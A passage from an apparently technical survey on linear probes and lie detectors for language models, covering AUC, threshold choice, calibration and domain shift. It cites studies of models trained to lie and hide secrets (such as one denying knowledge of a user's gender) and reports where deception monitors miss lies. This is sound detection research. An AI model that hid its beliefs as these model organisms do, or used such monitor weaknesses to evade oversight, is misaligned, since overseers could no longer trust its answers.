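These shifts leave AUC unchanged only when they affect the whole test set equally. If the chemistry statements in a mixed test set all score higher than the city statements, a false statement about chemistry can outscore a true one about a city, and AUC falls too.

### When the ranking carries over and the threshold does not

Sadhu and colleagues measured how often this happens across 20 domains, including European data protection law, US health privacy law, rules on cryptocurrency, and the content policies of Google and Reddit. For each domain, they computed a difference-in-means direction from the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. They chose the layer and the threshold on separate portions of the data and tested on a final portion. Then they applied each domain's direction and threshold to the other 19 domains,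 for a total of 380 ordered pairs.

| Measure | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy at the midpoint threshold | 0.903 | mean 0.880, worst tail 0.556 |
| False positive rate of a threshold set for 5% | 0.05 | median 0.07, 95th percentile 0.26–0.31 |
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.156 |

(Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Sadhu and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities with a logistic curve before measuring it.)

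The average loss of accuracy is 0.023, and under the normal model about half of that comes from the slightly lower AUC. The threshold matters more in the worst cases. AUC was at least 0.79 for all 380 pairs, and in the normal model an AUC of 0.79 still allows an accuracy of 0.72. An accuracy as low as 0.556 must therefore come mostly from the threshold, and a shift of roughly two standard deviations would produce it. Someone who applies a probe to one new domain could get one of these poor results, so the mean accuracy of 0.880 is not much reassurance.

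These scores also provide a check on the accuracy formula. Applying the formula to the AUC of each of the 20 domains and averaging the results gives a best accuracy of 0.89. This is close to the 0.903 that Sadhu and colleagues measured, even though they report that their scores violate the equal-variance assumption.

The study may overstate how well a *truthfulness* ranking would transfer between domains. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from the text and refitted the probe, its AUC was 0.955, no worse than before. The probe seems to detect a general impression that a case sounds like a violation, and the 20 directions were largely the same. A ranking based on such a broad cue transfers easily from health privacy to cryptocurrency.

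Sadhu and colleagues found a larger threshold problem in guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to flag harmful text. Guard models aren't probes, but they too combine a score with a threshold. On the compliance cases, Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.908 and WildGuard 0.875, but at their default thresholds both rarely flagged anything, and their F1 scores were 0.191 and 0.128. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations. Flagging every case in this balanced data would score 0.67.) Refitting the thresholds on compliance cases raised F1 to 0.833 and 0.814 without any change to the models.

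### When both the ranking and the threshold suffer

A change of writing style affects accuracy and AUC, though not equally. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto studied such changes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. A language model rewrote each pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand notes, and casual internet writing. For each of four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles.

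The mean AUC was 0.775 on textbook prose and averaged 0.095 lower in the other three styles, with the largest drop on clinical notes. The best cutoff for one of the language models ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a cutoff that suited one style could be almost useless in another.

Some of that range is probably noise. Each test set has only 200 statements, and when accuracy is nearly flat over a wide range of cutoffs, a few statements can decide which cutoff is best. But miscalibration was severe everywhere. The raw probabilities had a mean calibration error of 0.341 across the 16 combinations of model and style, and refitting them with a logistic curve reduced it to 0.135. The refit stretches and shifts the scores without reordering them, so it doesn't change AUC.

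The truth direction is robust to style compared with the threshold, and Mishra and colleagues call it "largely robust", but the ranking still gets worse when the style changes. In the normal model, a fall in AUC from 0.775 to 0.680 means the separation shrinks by more than a third, from about 1.07 to 0.66, and the best attainable accuracy drops from 0.70 to 0.63. Choosing a new cutoff for each style would therefore only partly restore the accuracy the probe could reach on textbook prose.

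Lie detectors' performance falls more steeply when the lying comes from training instead of from a prompt. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first tested their detectors on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, where a system prompt told the language model to be honest or led it to lie. They then tested the detectors on 13 "model organisms", language models they had trained to hide something. One assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine word endings when it translated a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. These models reasoned about their secrets in a written chain of thought, and the researchers discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

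Two of the detectors are probes. The Apollo probe is trained on activations from factual statements paired with system prompts that encourage honesty or deception, and it scores an answer by averaging over the answer's tokens. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation when the language model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The third detector, Unrelated Questions, is a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering yes and no to 50 follow-up questions on other subjects, rather than its activations.

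The first two numeric columns in this table are medians that Cooney and colleagues report. The last two are the normal model's predictions from the AUC, first with the best threshold and then with a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers.

| Detector and kind of lying | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Predicted, best threshold | Predicted, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, prompted | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
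| Apollo, trained | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Did-You-Lie, prompted | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Did-You-Lie, trained | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Unrelated Questions, prompted | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Unrelated Questions, trained | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

With trained lying, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is 0.52, barely above chance, but its AUC is 0.75, which means it still ranks a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. A well-placed threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at that AUC. Worse ranking and a badly placed threshold therefore each account for about half of the fall in balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.52.

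Cooney and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of a language model's replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, rather than to maximize balanced accuracy. This strict threshold suits a monitor that must not raise constant false alarms, but it proved delicate when they tried to replicate the original Apollo result. If honest answers about hidden behavior score about the same as ordinary chat, such a threshold would catch only 8 or 9% of the lies at an AUC of 0.75, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. A strict threshold and weaker separation are therefore enough to explain the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52, without any shift in scores.

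On *prompted* lying, the equal-variance model predicts that a threshold with 1% false positives should give the Apollo probe a balanced accuracy of about 0.66, but the probe got 0.85. Honest trivia answers may have scored higher than ordinary chat, which would have accidentally put the threshold close to the midpoint between honest answers and lies. Or the scores of lies may be much more spread out than those of honest answers, so that more lies exceed a strict threshold than the model predicts. The medians aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

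The comparison between the two probes also depends on the measure. Cooney and colleagues conclude that Did-You-Lie keeps the most signal on the trained models among the detectors that don't read the chain of thought. Its balanced accuracy is far higher than the Apollo probe's (0.65 against 0.52), but both have an AUC of 0.75. Most of Did-You-Lie's lead therefore seems to come from where its threshold fell, not from better ranking. These figures are medians over 13 closely related models, so neither the lead nor the tie is precise.

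To test whether training caused the decline, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B model the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt. Did-You-Lie did well, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The Apollo probe had an AUC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, and Unrelated Questions had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70 and a balanced accuracy of 0.51. This kind of lie is therefore hard for the last two detectors to catch even without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning appears to have caused the decline in Did-You-Lie.

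The fourth detector, another language model called GPT-5.5 Pro, had the best result on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It reads the full transcript, including the chain of thought, and rates its confidence that the answer is a lie from 0 to 10. Cooney and colleagues used their judgment to set the cutoff for a lie at 8 or more. They caution that the comparison favors this detector because they had kept only answers whose chain of thought revealed what the answering model believed.

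### When no threshold would help

When a probe's ranking is close to random, the choice of threshold hardly affects accuracy. Mishra and colleagues also applied their MedQA probes to MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. AUC fell by 0.21 on average, to between 0.52 and 0.60 depending on the language model. In the normal model, the highest possible accuracy at an AUC of 0.60 is 0.57.

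Mishra and colleagues suspect the drop comes from the way the Indian exam's wrong answers were written, but they reached that explanation by ruling out others and haven't tested it directly. A different source of questions isn't enough to explain the drop, because the same probes lost only 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The format doesn't explain it either. When they rewrote 100 of the Indian questions in the style of MedQA, the AUC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals.

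Even when a probe has a low AUC on new data, the language model's activations may still separate true from false statements along a different direction. If they do, training a new probe on the new data would find that direction. Mishra and colleagues trained on all four writing styles at once, which raised AUC by an average of 0.061 on the three styles the textbook probe had not been trained on. This recovered about two-thirds of the AUC that the textbook probe had lost.

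Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found cases where training a new probe does not restore the separation. They altered the surface form of statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, reordering the clauses to match Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which changes the meaning, and reversed the labels to match. For every version they trained new probes and tested them on held-out statements of the same version, so the direction, the constant and the threshold were all fitted to the altered text.

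AUC still declined. For Llama 3.1 8B on the true and false statements of Azaria and Mitchell, both a linear and a nonlinear probe started with an AUC of 0.96 or above and got worse as the altered text became less predictable to the language model. The same trend appeared on three other data sets and in four families of models. It also appeared when Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether each statement was true, and when they kept only the benchmark questions that the model had answered correctly. Neither a faulty probe nor gaps in the model's knowledge can therefore fully explain the decline. Heavy typos may make some statements unreadable, which would explain part of it, but that explanation works less well for a competent translation.

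This result and the medical one conflict less than they appear to. The clinical and casual rewrites in the medical study were also far less predictable than the originals, and AUC fell there too. Mishra and colleagues call a loss of about 0.10 modest because the style changed so much, while Haller and colleagues describe the loss in their tests as a collapse. In both studies, separation declined when the wording changed, and a better threshold could not repair that loss.

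### How to separate the two causes

The part of the accuracy loss that comes from the threshold is the best attainable accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy at the carried-over threshold on that data. The part that comes from the ranking is the best attainable accuracy on the old data minus the best attainable accuracy on the new data.

In the worked example, accuracy was 0.61 with the carried-over threshold and would have been 0.89 with the best one, so the carried-over threshold lowered accuracy by 0.28. The best attainable accuracy on the old data was 0.84, so better ranking added 0.05. A different threshold would have more than reversed the fall from 0.84 to 0.61, but a researcher who saw only that fall might conclude that the probe had stopped working on the new topic.

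For published results that include AUC but not the best attainable accuracy, the normal model supplies an estimate. For the detectors in *Did you lie?*, moving from prompted to trained lying gives:

| Detector | Estimated loss from ranking | Estimated loss from threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Better thresholds would therefore help the Apollo probe most. They would do little for Unrelated Questions, whose estimated ceiling on the trained models is 0.59.

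Measuring the best accuracy directly is better than estimating it, but choosing the threshold with the test labels fits it to chance features of that test set, so the result is slightly too high. In the medical study, the best accuracies on textbook prose averaged 0.733 over the four language models, compared with 0.70 from the normal model, and choosing the best threshold on only 200 statements may explain some of the difference. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the threshold on half of the new labelled data and measuring accuracy on the other half. If the share of false statements differs between the old and new data, they should use balanced accuracy throughout. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of the changed base rate for a loss from one of the other two causes.

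The error rates at the carried-over threshold are informative too. With equal variances, the true positive rate $t$ and the false positive rate $f$ give both the separation and the position of the threshold:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(t) - \Phi^{-1}(f), \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(t) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right]$$

In the worked example, $t$ is 0.999 and $f$ is 0.77. The inverse normal values of the unrounded rates are 3.25 and 0.75, which gives a separation of 2.5 and a threshold 2 standard deviations below the midpoint. The method becomes unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 1, because a few statements can then change the inverse normal value a lot. If a probe flags none of the lies or all of them, the formula gives no finite answer, and measuring how well the probe ranks them requires the original scores.

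## How do studies set the threshold, and how much depends on it?

In the last section's worked example, a probe kept its old threshold on a new topic and its accuracy fell to 0.61, although its AUC rose to 0.96. Keeping the old threshold was only one option. Studies of probes mostly use one of five rules, and the same scores give a different accuracy under each:

| Rule | Data it needs | Accuracy in the example |
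|---|---|---|
| Keep a probability of 0.5 | None | 0.61 |
| Use the mean score of the test set | Test statements without labels | 0.89 |
| Maximize the true minus the false positive rate (Youden) | Labelled statements, often the test set itself | 0.89 or slightly more |
| Tune on held-out labels | Labelled statements from the new topic, separate from the test set | 0.89 or slightly less |
| Use the 99th percentile of scores on unrelated chat | Ordinary replies, assumed honest | 0.78 or 0.85 |

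Logistic regression turns a score $s$ into a probability that the statement is false, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and a **threshold of 0.5** labels the statement false when $s$ is positive. This threshold needs no new data and cannot inflate accuracy, but it depends entirely on the probe's constant term, which reflects the share of false statements in the training set. If a third of the training statements are false instead of half, every score drops by about ln 2, or 0.69, and a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.43.

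Marks and Tegmark set the threshold at the mean score of the test set by subtracting each data set's own mean activation and then applying a probe without a constant. A shift that moves all the scores together therefore has no effect. In the example, half the statements are false, so the mean falls exactly midway between the two classes. If only 10% were false, the mean would be close to the scores of the true statements, and the probe would flag 40% of the true statements as false. The rule therefore makes a probe look better than it should on balanced test sets, and it cannot classify a single statement on its own.

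**Youden.** This rule picks the threshold where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. Balanced accuracy is half of one plus that difference, so the same threshold maximizes balanced accuracy. When researchers fit it to the test labels, the result comes out too high. For scores unrelated to the labels, with $n$ false and $n$ true statements, the chance that the largest difference exceeds $x$ is about $e^{-nx^2}$. Averaging over this distribution gives an expected accuracy of

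$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}} \approx 0.5 + \frac{0.44}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A useless detector would thus score about 0.53 with 200 statements in each class and 0.57 with 40.

Setting the threshold on one part of the labelled data and testing the probe on the rest, as the last section suggested, removes this bias. But the result then measures how well the probe does with labelled examples from the new topic, which a user may not have.

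A researcher can set the threshold by running the probe on ordinary chat replies and picking the score that only 1% of them exceed. This requires no examples of lying, but the threshold depends on a few extreme replies. With 1,000 replies, only ten score above it, and the true share of ordinary replies that exceed it could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

The rule also doesn't limit how many honest replies the probe flags in the test. If chat replies score like the true statements on the new topic, the probe catches 57% of the false statements and its accuracy is 0.78. If chat replies score like the true statements on the old topic, the probe catches 97% of the false statements but flags 28% of the new topic's true statements, even though its nominal false positive rate is 1%.

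### What truthfulness studies report

Early studies tended to report either accuracy or AUC. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether probes could still find the right answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was wrong. Both studies used AUC, so neither had to choose a threshold for its main results.

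Later studies more often report AUC alongside a measure that needs a threshold. Examples are *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Apollo probe; *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which compared two kinds of factual error; and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), which compared probes with other detectors.

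| Study | Measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell (SAPLMA), 2023 | Accuracy | Probability 0.5; for statements the language model generated, also one from held-out data |
| Marks and Tegmark, 2023 | Accuracy | Mean of each data set |
| Mallen and colleagues, 2023 | AUC | None |
| Orgad and colleagues, 2025 | AUC | None |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025 | AUC, recall | 1% of replies to unrelated chat |
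| Cheang and colleagues, 2025 | AUC, true positive rate, true negative rate | Five fixed values from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Aiersilan, 2026 | AUC, accuracy, F1 | 0.5 for probes, Youden for other detectors |
| *Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026 | AUC, recall | Probability 0.5 |
| Cooney and colleagues, 2026 | Balanced accuracy, AUC, recall | 1% of replies to unrelated chat |

The 2023 results are outdated as measurements of language models, since newer systems have long replaced OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2, but their threshold rules still matter when comparing numbers across papers. Marks and Tegmark's accuracy on a new data set includes a correction for shifted scores, unlike SAPLMA's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

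*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection of lies used in several later studies, has results in both balanced accuracy and AUC. Cooney and colleagues summarize its balanced accuracies as near chance in many settings. Balanced accuracy near chance does not by itself show whether the ranking or the threshold failed, and the same is true of their own results on models trained to lie.

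### The Apollo probe and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported some of the strongest results for any deception probe, with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across their test sets. They set a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies to the Alpaca instructions, and reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at that threshold.

The Apollo probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages across the Alpaca replies. When Cooney and colleagues tried to replicate the results, they found that the released code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and took the 99th percentile of the pool. They could reproduce the published performance only by copying this step.

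Correcting the threshold lowered the share of deceptive roleplaying replies that the probe detected (its recall) from 96% to 73.2%.

Recall can fall only when the threshold rises, so the released threshold must have been too low, and more than 1% of Alpaca replies must have exceeded it. This is a little surprising because averages vary less than individual tokens. One might therefore expect the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens to be higher than that of the averages, which would have made the released threshold too strict.

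Differences in reply length could explain this. Take 95 replies of 200 tokens each, in which every token scores below 0.2, and five replies of ten tokens each, in which every token scores about 1. The pool holds 19,050 tokens, of which the top 1% is about 190. Only 50 of those come from the short replies, so the pooled threshold falls below 0.2 and the probe flags all five short replies. Its false positive rate is 5%. A threshold based on the 100 reply averages would have let through only one. (The numbers are invented, and the actual Alpaca scores may differ from them in other ways.)

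The error cannot have changed the AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank deceptive replies against honest ones. The code computes the threshold after the probe has scored the replies, so the threshold does not affect the scores or their ranking. An error in how the code scored the *test* replies, such as taking the highest token score instead of the average, could have changed the ranking and therefore the AUC.

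The published AUCs therefore still hold after this correction, but the recall figures do not. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected figure only for the roleplaying data. But a higher threshold cannot raise recall on any data set, so the original range of 95% to 99% is best read as an upper limit.

If the deceptive replies' scores are normally distributed, a fall in recall from 96% to 73.2% corresponds to raising the threshold by 1.1 standard deviations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that threshold selection was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could alter recall a lot. Cooney and colleagues list fragile threshold calibration among the recurring problems that can substantially affect headline results.

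Their own results for prompted lying are similarly hard to interpret. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.84 on the closely related Qwen 3.6 27B. When they trained the probe on more varied examples, the order reversed, to 0.82 and 0.92. Without AUC for each version, one cannot tell whether the new training data changed the probe's direction or mostly moved the threshold relative to the replies' scores.

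### Different rules for probes and baselines

A comparison within a single paper can also use unequal thresholds. Aiersilan tested linear and nonlinear probes on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four data sets of 400 items each that paired true answers or claims with false ones. The probes were compared with other detectors, including INSIDE, which measures how much a model's internal states vary across ten sampled continuations, and attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens.

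The accuracy figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the probes and each other detector's own Youden threshold. The following results are for a set of simple synthetic statements, except for INSIDE, whose figures are averages over all 12 combinations of model and data set.

| Detector | Threshold | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Llama | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.933 |
| Nonlinear probe, Llama | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.988 |
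| Linear probe, Mistral | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.913 |
| Nonlinear probe, Mistral | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.975 |
| INSIDE, average | Youden | 0.500 | 0.534 |

INSIDE has no signal on average, yet its accuracy is 3.4 percentage points above chance. That is close to the 3.1-point gain that the formula for a useless detector would predict if the threshold had been fitted to the same 400 items used to calculate accuracy, with 200 in each class.

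The linear probe on Llama has the opposite problem. Its AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold separates the true and false statements almost perfectly, so the fixed threshold lowered the probe's accuracy by nearly 7 points. The unequal rules therefore understate the probes' advantage. Aiersilan's conclusion that probes outperform INSIDE still holds because the gap is so large, but unequal rules could change the ranking when detectors are closer. Attention entropy reached an accuracy of 0.863 on one data set with an AUC of 0.941, while a linear probe on another data set reached only 0.858 with a higher AUC of 0.955. The different data sets rule out a direct comparison, but this order is what one would expect when only one detector gets a fitted threshold.

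Accuracy can give an unfair comparison of two probes' directions even when both probes use the same threshold rule. Aiersilan concludes from the AUCs that the truth signal is approximately linear, since nonlinear probes add almost nothing. Accuracy alone on the synthetic data would probably lead a reader to the opposite conclusion, because the nonlinear probe leads by 5.5 points on Llama and 6.2 on Mistral. The linear probe probably has a badly placed constant. It had only about 90 training updates, which may not have been enough for the constant and weights to settle.

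A fairer comparison would choose every detector's threshold on the same validation items and measure accuracy on the same test items. The study already set aside 10% of each data set for validation, which is only 40 items. The thresholds would therefore be noisy, but the noise would affect all the detectors.

### Are the probabilities calibrated?

If a probe is calibrated, 80% of the statements it gives a 0.8 probability of being false are false, and the same holds for every other probability. The most accurate threshold for a calibrated probe is 0.5, because every statement above it is more likely false than true. If another threshold is clearly more accurate, as for the linear probe on Llama, the probe is not calibrated on that data.

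A probe may also be miscalibrated without losing any accuracy at 0.5, as in a study by Cheang and colleagues. They had language models complete facts about people, such as the name of someone's father or a date of birth, and divided the wrong answers into two groups. An *associated* hallucination relies on something the model has learned about the person. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city strongly linked to him. An *unassociated* hallucination is closer to a guess about someone the model has learned little about.

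To sort the errors, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predicted next token changed. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. They then trained detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers, with 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. On LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token had an AUC of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones.

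Cheang and colleagues also report how the error rates change with the threshold. "Caught" is the percentage of hallucinations that score above the threshold, and "false alarms" is the percentage of correct answers that score above it.

| Threshold | Unassociated: caught | Associated: caught | Unassociated: false alarms | Associated: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 69.7% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
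| 0.3 | 87.9% | 64.4% | 11.2% | 36.7% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 60.1% | 7.5% | 32.1% |
| 0.7 | 86.7% | 53.4% | 5.8% | 27.5% |
| 0.9 | 83.8% | 43.3% | 3.7% | 22.9% |

When the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of hallucinations caught falls by only 6 points for unassociated hallucinations but by 26 points for associated ones. The threshold still matters in the easier, unassociated case, because raising it cuts the share of correct answers wrongly flagged from about 17% to 4%.

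Balanced accuracy shows little of the threshold's effect. For associated hallucinations, it is 0.64 at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.60 at 0.9, but the choice of threshold determines whether the detector catches 70% of the errors or 43%.

The same rates can serve as a check on calibration. Reading the scores as probabilities, one can calculate what share of the answers in each range were actually hallucinations, given that the test set is half hallucinations:

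| Score | Unassociated: share of answers | Unassociated: actually wrong | Associated: share of answers | Associated: actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 47% | 11% | 44% | 34% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 10% | 32% | 23% | 58% |
| Above 0.9 | 44% | 96% | 33% | 65% |

The detector estimates the probability that an answer is wrong. Its extreme estimates are about right for unassociated hallucinations but far too confident for associated ones, where only 65% of answers scored above 0.9 are wrong and 34% of those scored below 0.1 are still wrong. Its calibration error must be at least 0.19.

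One likely reason is that the training set was small. An activation in LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, about twice the number of training examples. With so few examples, a linear probe can usually separate its training data perfectly even when the signal is weak. Logistic regression without enough regularization (a penalty on large weights) will then push the training probabilities toward 0 and 1.

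Dividing all the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities would reduce this overconfidence without changing accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, because every statement would stay on the same side of it. Correcting a shift in the scores requires changing the constant added to them. The logistic refit that Mishra and colleagues used on their medical probes can correct both the spread of the scores and the added constant. Division and refitting both preserve the order of the scores, so even an excellent AUC is no evidence that a probe's probabilities are well calibrated.

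A probe that is well calibrated on one data set may not be on another. Sadhu and colleagues' probes lost their calibration on other domains, though their AUC barely changed. There is therefore little evidence that a probe's output of 0.9 on new material means a 90% chance of falsehood.

### Should the threshold stay at 0.5?

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, defend a fixed threshold of 0.5 because it exposes how unreliable a probe's probabilities are on new data. Their probes detect malicious prompts instead of falsehoods, but the argument applies equally well to truthfulness. They trained each probe on 28 data sets and tested it on a 29th, with each data set serving as the test set in turn.

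One argument for a fixed threshold is that it measures how the probe would perform if a developer shipped it without calibration data from the new domain. A threshold of 0.5, the midpoint of the probability scale, uses no information from the test set. Tuning the threshold for each new data set would test the probe and the calibration method together, so a good result might come more from the calibration than from the probe.

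Another reason was that 22 of the 29 data sets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so AUC can't be calculated for them. Accuracy at 0.5 still can. On the malicious sets it equals recall, and on the harmless sets it is the share of prompts the probe doesn't flag. On APIGen-MT, a data set of harmless conversations involving software tools, all five probe designs scored below 3%, meaning they flagged more than 97% of the prompts. AUC could not have revealed this failure because the data set has no malicious prompts to rank against the harmless ones.

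Different probe designs also scored best on the two measures. A probe that weights tokens by attention had the best average AUC, 0.918, over the seven data sets with both classes. A probe that selects the highest-scoring tokens had the best accuracy across all the data sets, 0.821 against 0.810. Part of that disagreement may arise because the two figures cover different sets of data.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* uses AUC as its main measure because it studies how well a language model's representations separate truthful from deceptive replies, which should not depend on where a particular probe's threshold falls. It also reports recall at a threshold of 0.5, and those results show why the choice of measure matters. The results below come from an early layer of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. In the Convincing Game, the model tries to persuade a user of something false about itself, and in Harm-Pressure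 Choice it gives wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects.

| Probe | Data set | AUC | Recall at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Convincing Game | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Difference in means | Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Truth2D | Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 | 0.39 |

(Truth2D first reduces the activations to two directions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is affirmative or negated.)

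The difference-in-means probe ranks replies equally well on the two data sets, but at a threshold of 0.5 it detects nearly all the lies in one and none in the other. Taking a difference of means does not ensure that 0.5 falls between the classes, so the probe's recall at that threshold is largely accidental. The recall of 0.00 therefore does not show that the activations hold no information about the lies it missed, though an AUC of 0.62 is weak evidence that they hold much.

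The case for 0.5 assumes that a developer would ship a probe with that threshold, but most could at least collect harmless text and set the threshold at a percentile of the probe's scores on it. David and colleagues do something similar when they measure the effect of typing errors on new data sets. They reset the threshold for each data set and condition so that the false positive rate is 1%. Their probes also use class weights that treat malicious examples, which make up 32% of the data, as if they were half. A probability of 0.5 without those weights would correspond to about 0.68 with them, so the meaning of a 0.5 threshold depends partly on a choice made in training.

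AUC depends on the direction a particular probe uses. On replies in which models falsely deny hazardous knowledge, the logistic probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* had an AUC of 0.14. A new probe trained on half of that data had an AUC of 0.94 on the other half. The new probe read activations from a follow-up question about deception, so the gap does not come from training data alone. Still, a low AUC for a probe trained on other data cannot show that the model fails to represent the lie.

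*Beyond Liars' Bench* acknowledges that real deployments would need strict limits on false positives, but it reports recall without the false positive rates needed to check a probe against such limits. The bounds from the earlier section let us calculate a minimum for those rates. Recall multiplied by the share of honest replies passed cannot exceed AUC, so the difference-in-means probe that catches 97% of lies in the Convincing Game must also flag at least 36% of the honest replies. At the deeper layer, its recall is 0.90 and its AUC is 0.44, so it must flag at least 51%.

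## When is a high or low AUC misleading about detection?

A monitor that checks every reply from a language model must raise few false alarms. If it wrongly flags 20% of honest replies, reviewers will soon stop reading the flags, so a realistic limit might be a false positive rate of 1% or less. AUC doesn't reflect this limit, because it is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and rates up to 1% make up only a hundredth of that range.

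A probe can therefore have an excellent AUC and still catch no false statements when the false positive rate must stay low. Suppose a test set has 1,000 true statements, of which 11 score above every false statement and 989 score below every false statement. The AUC is 0.989. But any threshold low enough to catch a false statement also flags those 11 true ones, for a false positive rate of 1.1%. If the limit is 1%, the probe catches no false statements.

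*Recall at a fixed false positive rate* measures performance at the limit directly. The researcher sets the threshold so that a chosen share $f$ of the true statements score above it, then reports the share of false statements that do. In the normal model with equal variances,

$$\text{recall at } f = \Phi\left(d' + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right)$$

| AUC | Recall at 10% false positives | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
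|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.92 | 76% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.96 | 88% | 56% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |

Even with an AUC of 0.96, a probe misses 44% of the false statements at a 1% false positive rate. Raising the AUC by only 0.03, to 0.99, reduces the misses to 17% at the same false positive rate.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents against a requirement, fixed in advance, of at least 80% recall at false positive limits of both 5% and 10%. A monitor that combined activations with observable features had an AUC of 0.957, but its recall was only 64% at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit. Cautious thresholds, which came with a guarantee of staying within the limit, may explain part of the shortfall. On 762 new requests from another data set, the threshold for the 5% limit had an actual false positive rate of 2.1%. Without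 the guarantee, a monitor on that data set reached 81% recall under the nominal 10% limit, but its false positive rate was 11.4%.

### Equal AUC, unequal recall

The table above assumes that scores are equally spread out for true and false statements. If they aren't, AUC no longer determines recall. Suppose three probes each give true statements scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their scores for false statements have standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 and means of 1.57, 1.99 and 3.14, respectively, all three probes have an AUC of 0.92.

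| Standard deviation of false statements | Recall at 1% false positives | Average recall from 0 to 1% | Recall at 10% | Recall at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 3% | 72% | 98% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 76% | 93% |
| 2 | 66% | 59% | 82% | 90% |

The widely spread probe catches about ten times as many false statements as the narrow one at 1% false positives, but at 30% it catches the fewest of the three because it gives some false statements very low scores. A monitor would never operate at 30%, but AUC gives that part of the curve as much weight as any other.

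The third column comes from the *partial AUC*, which is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate $f_0$:

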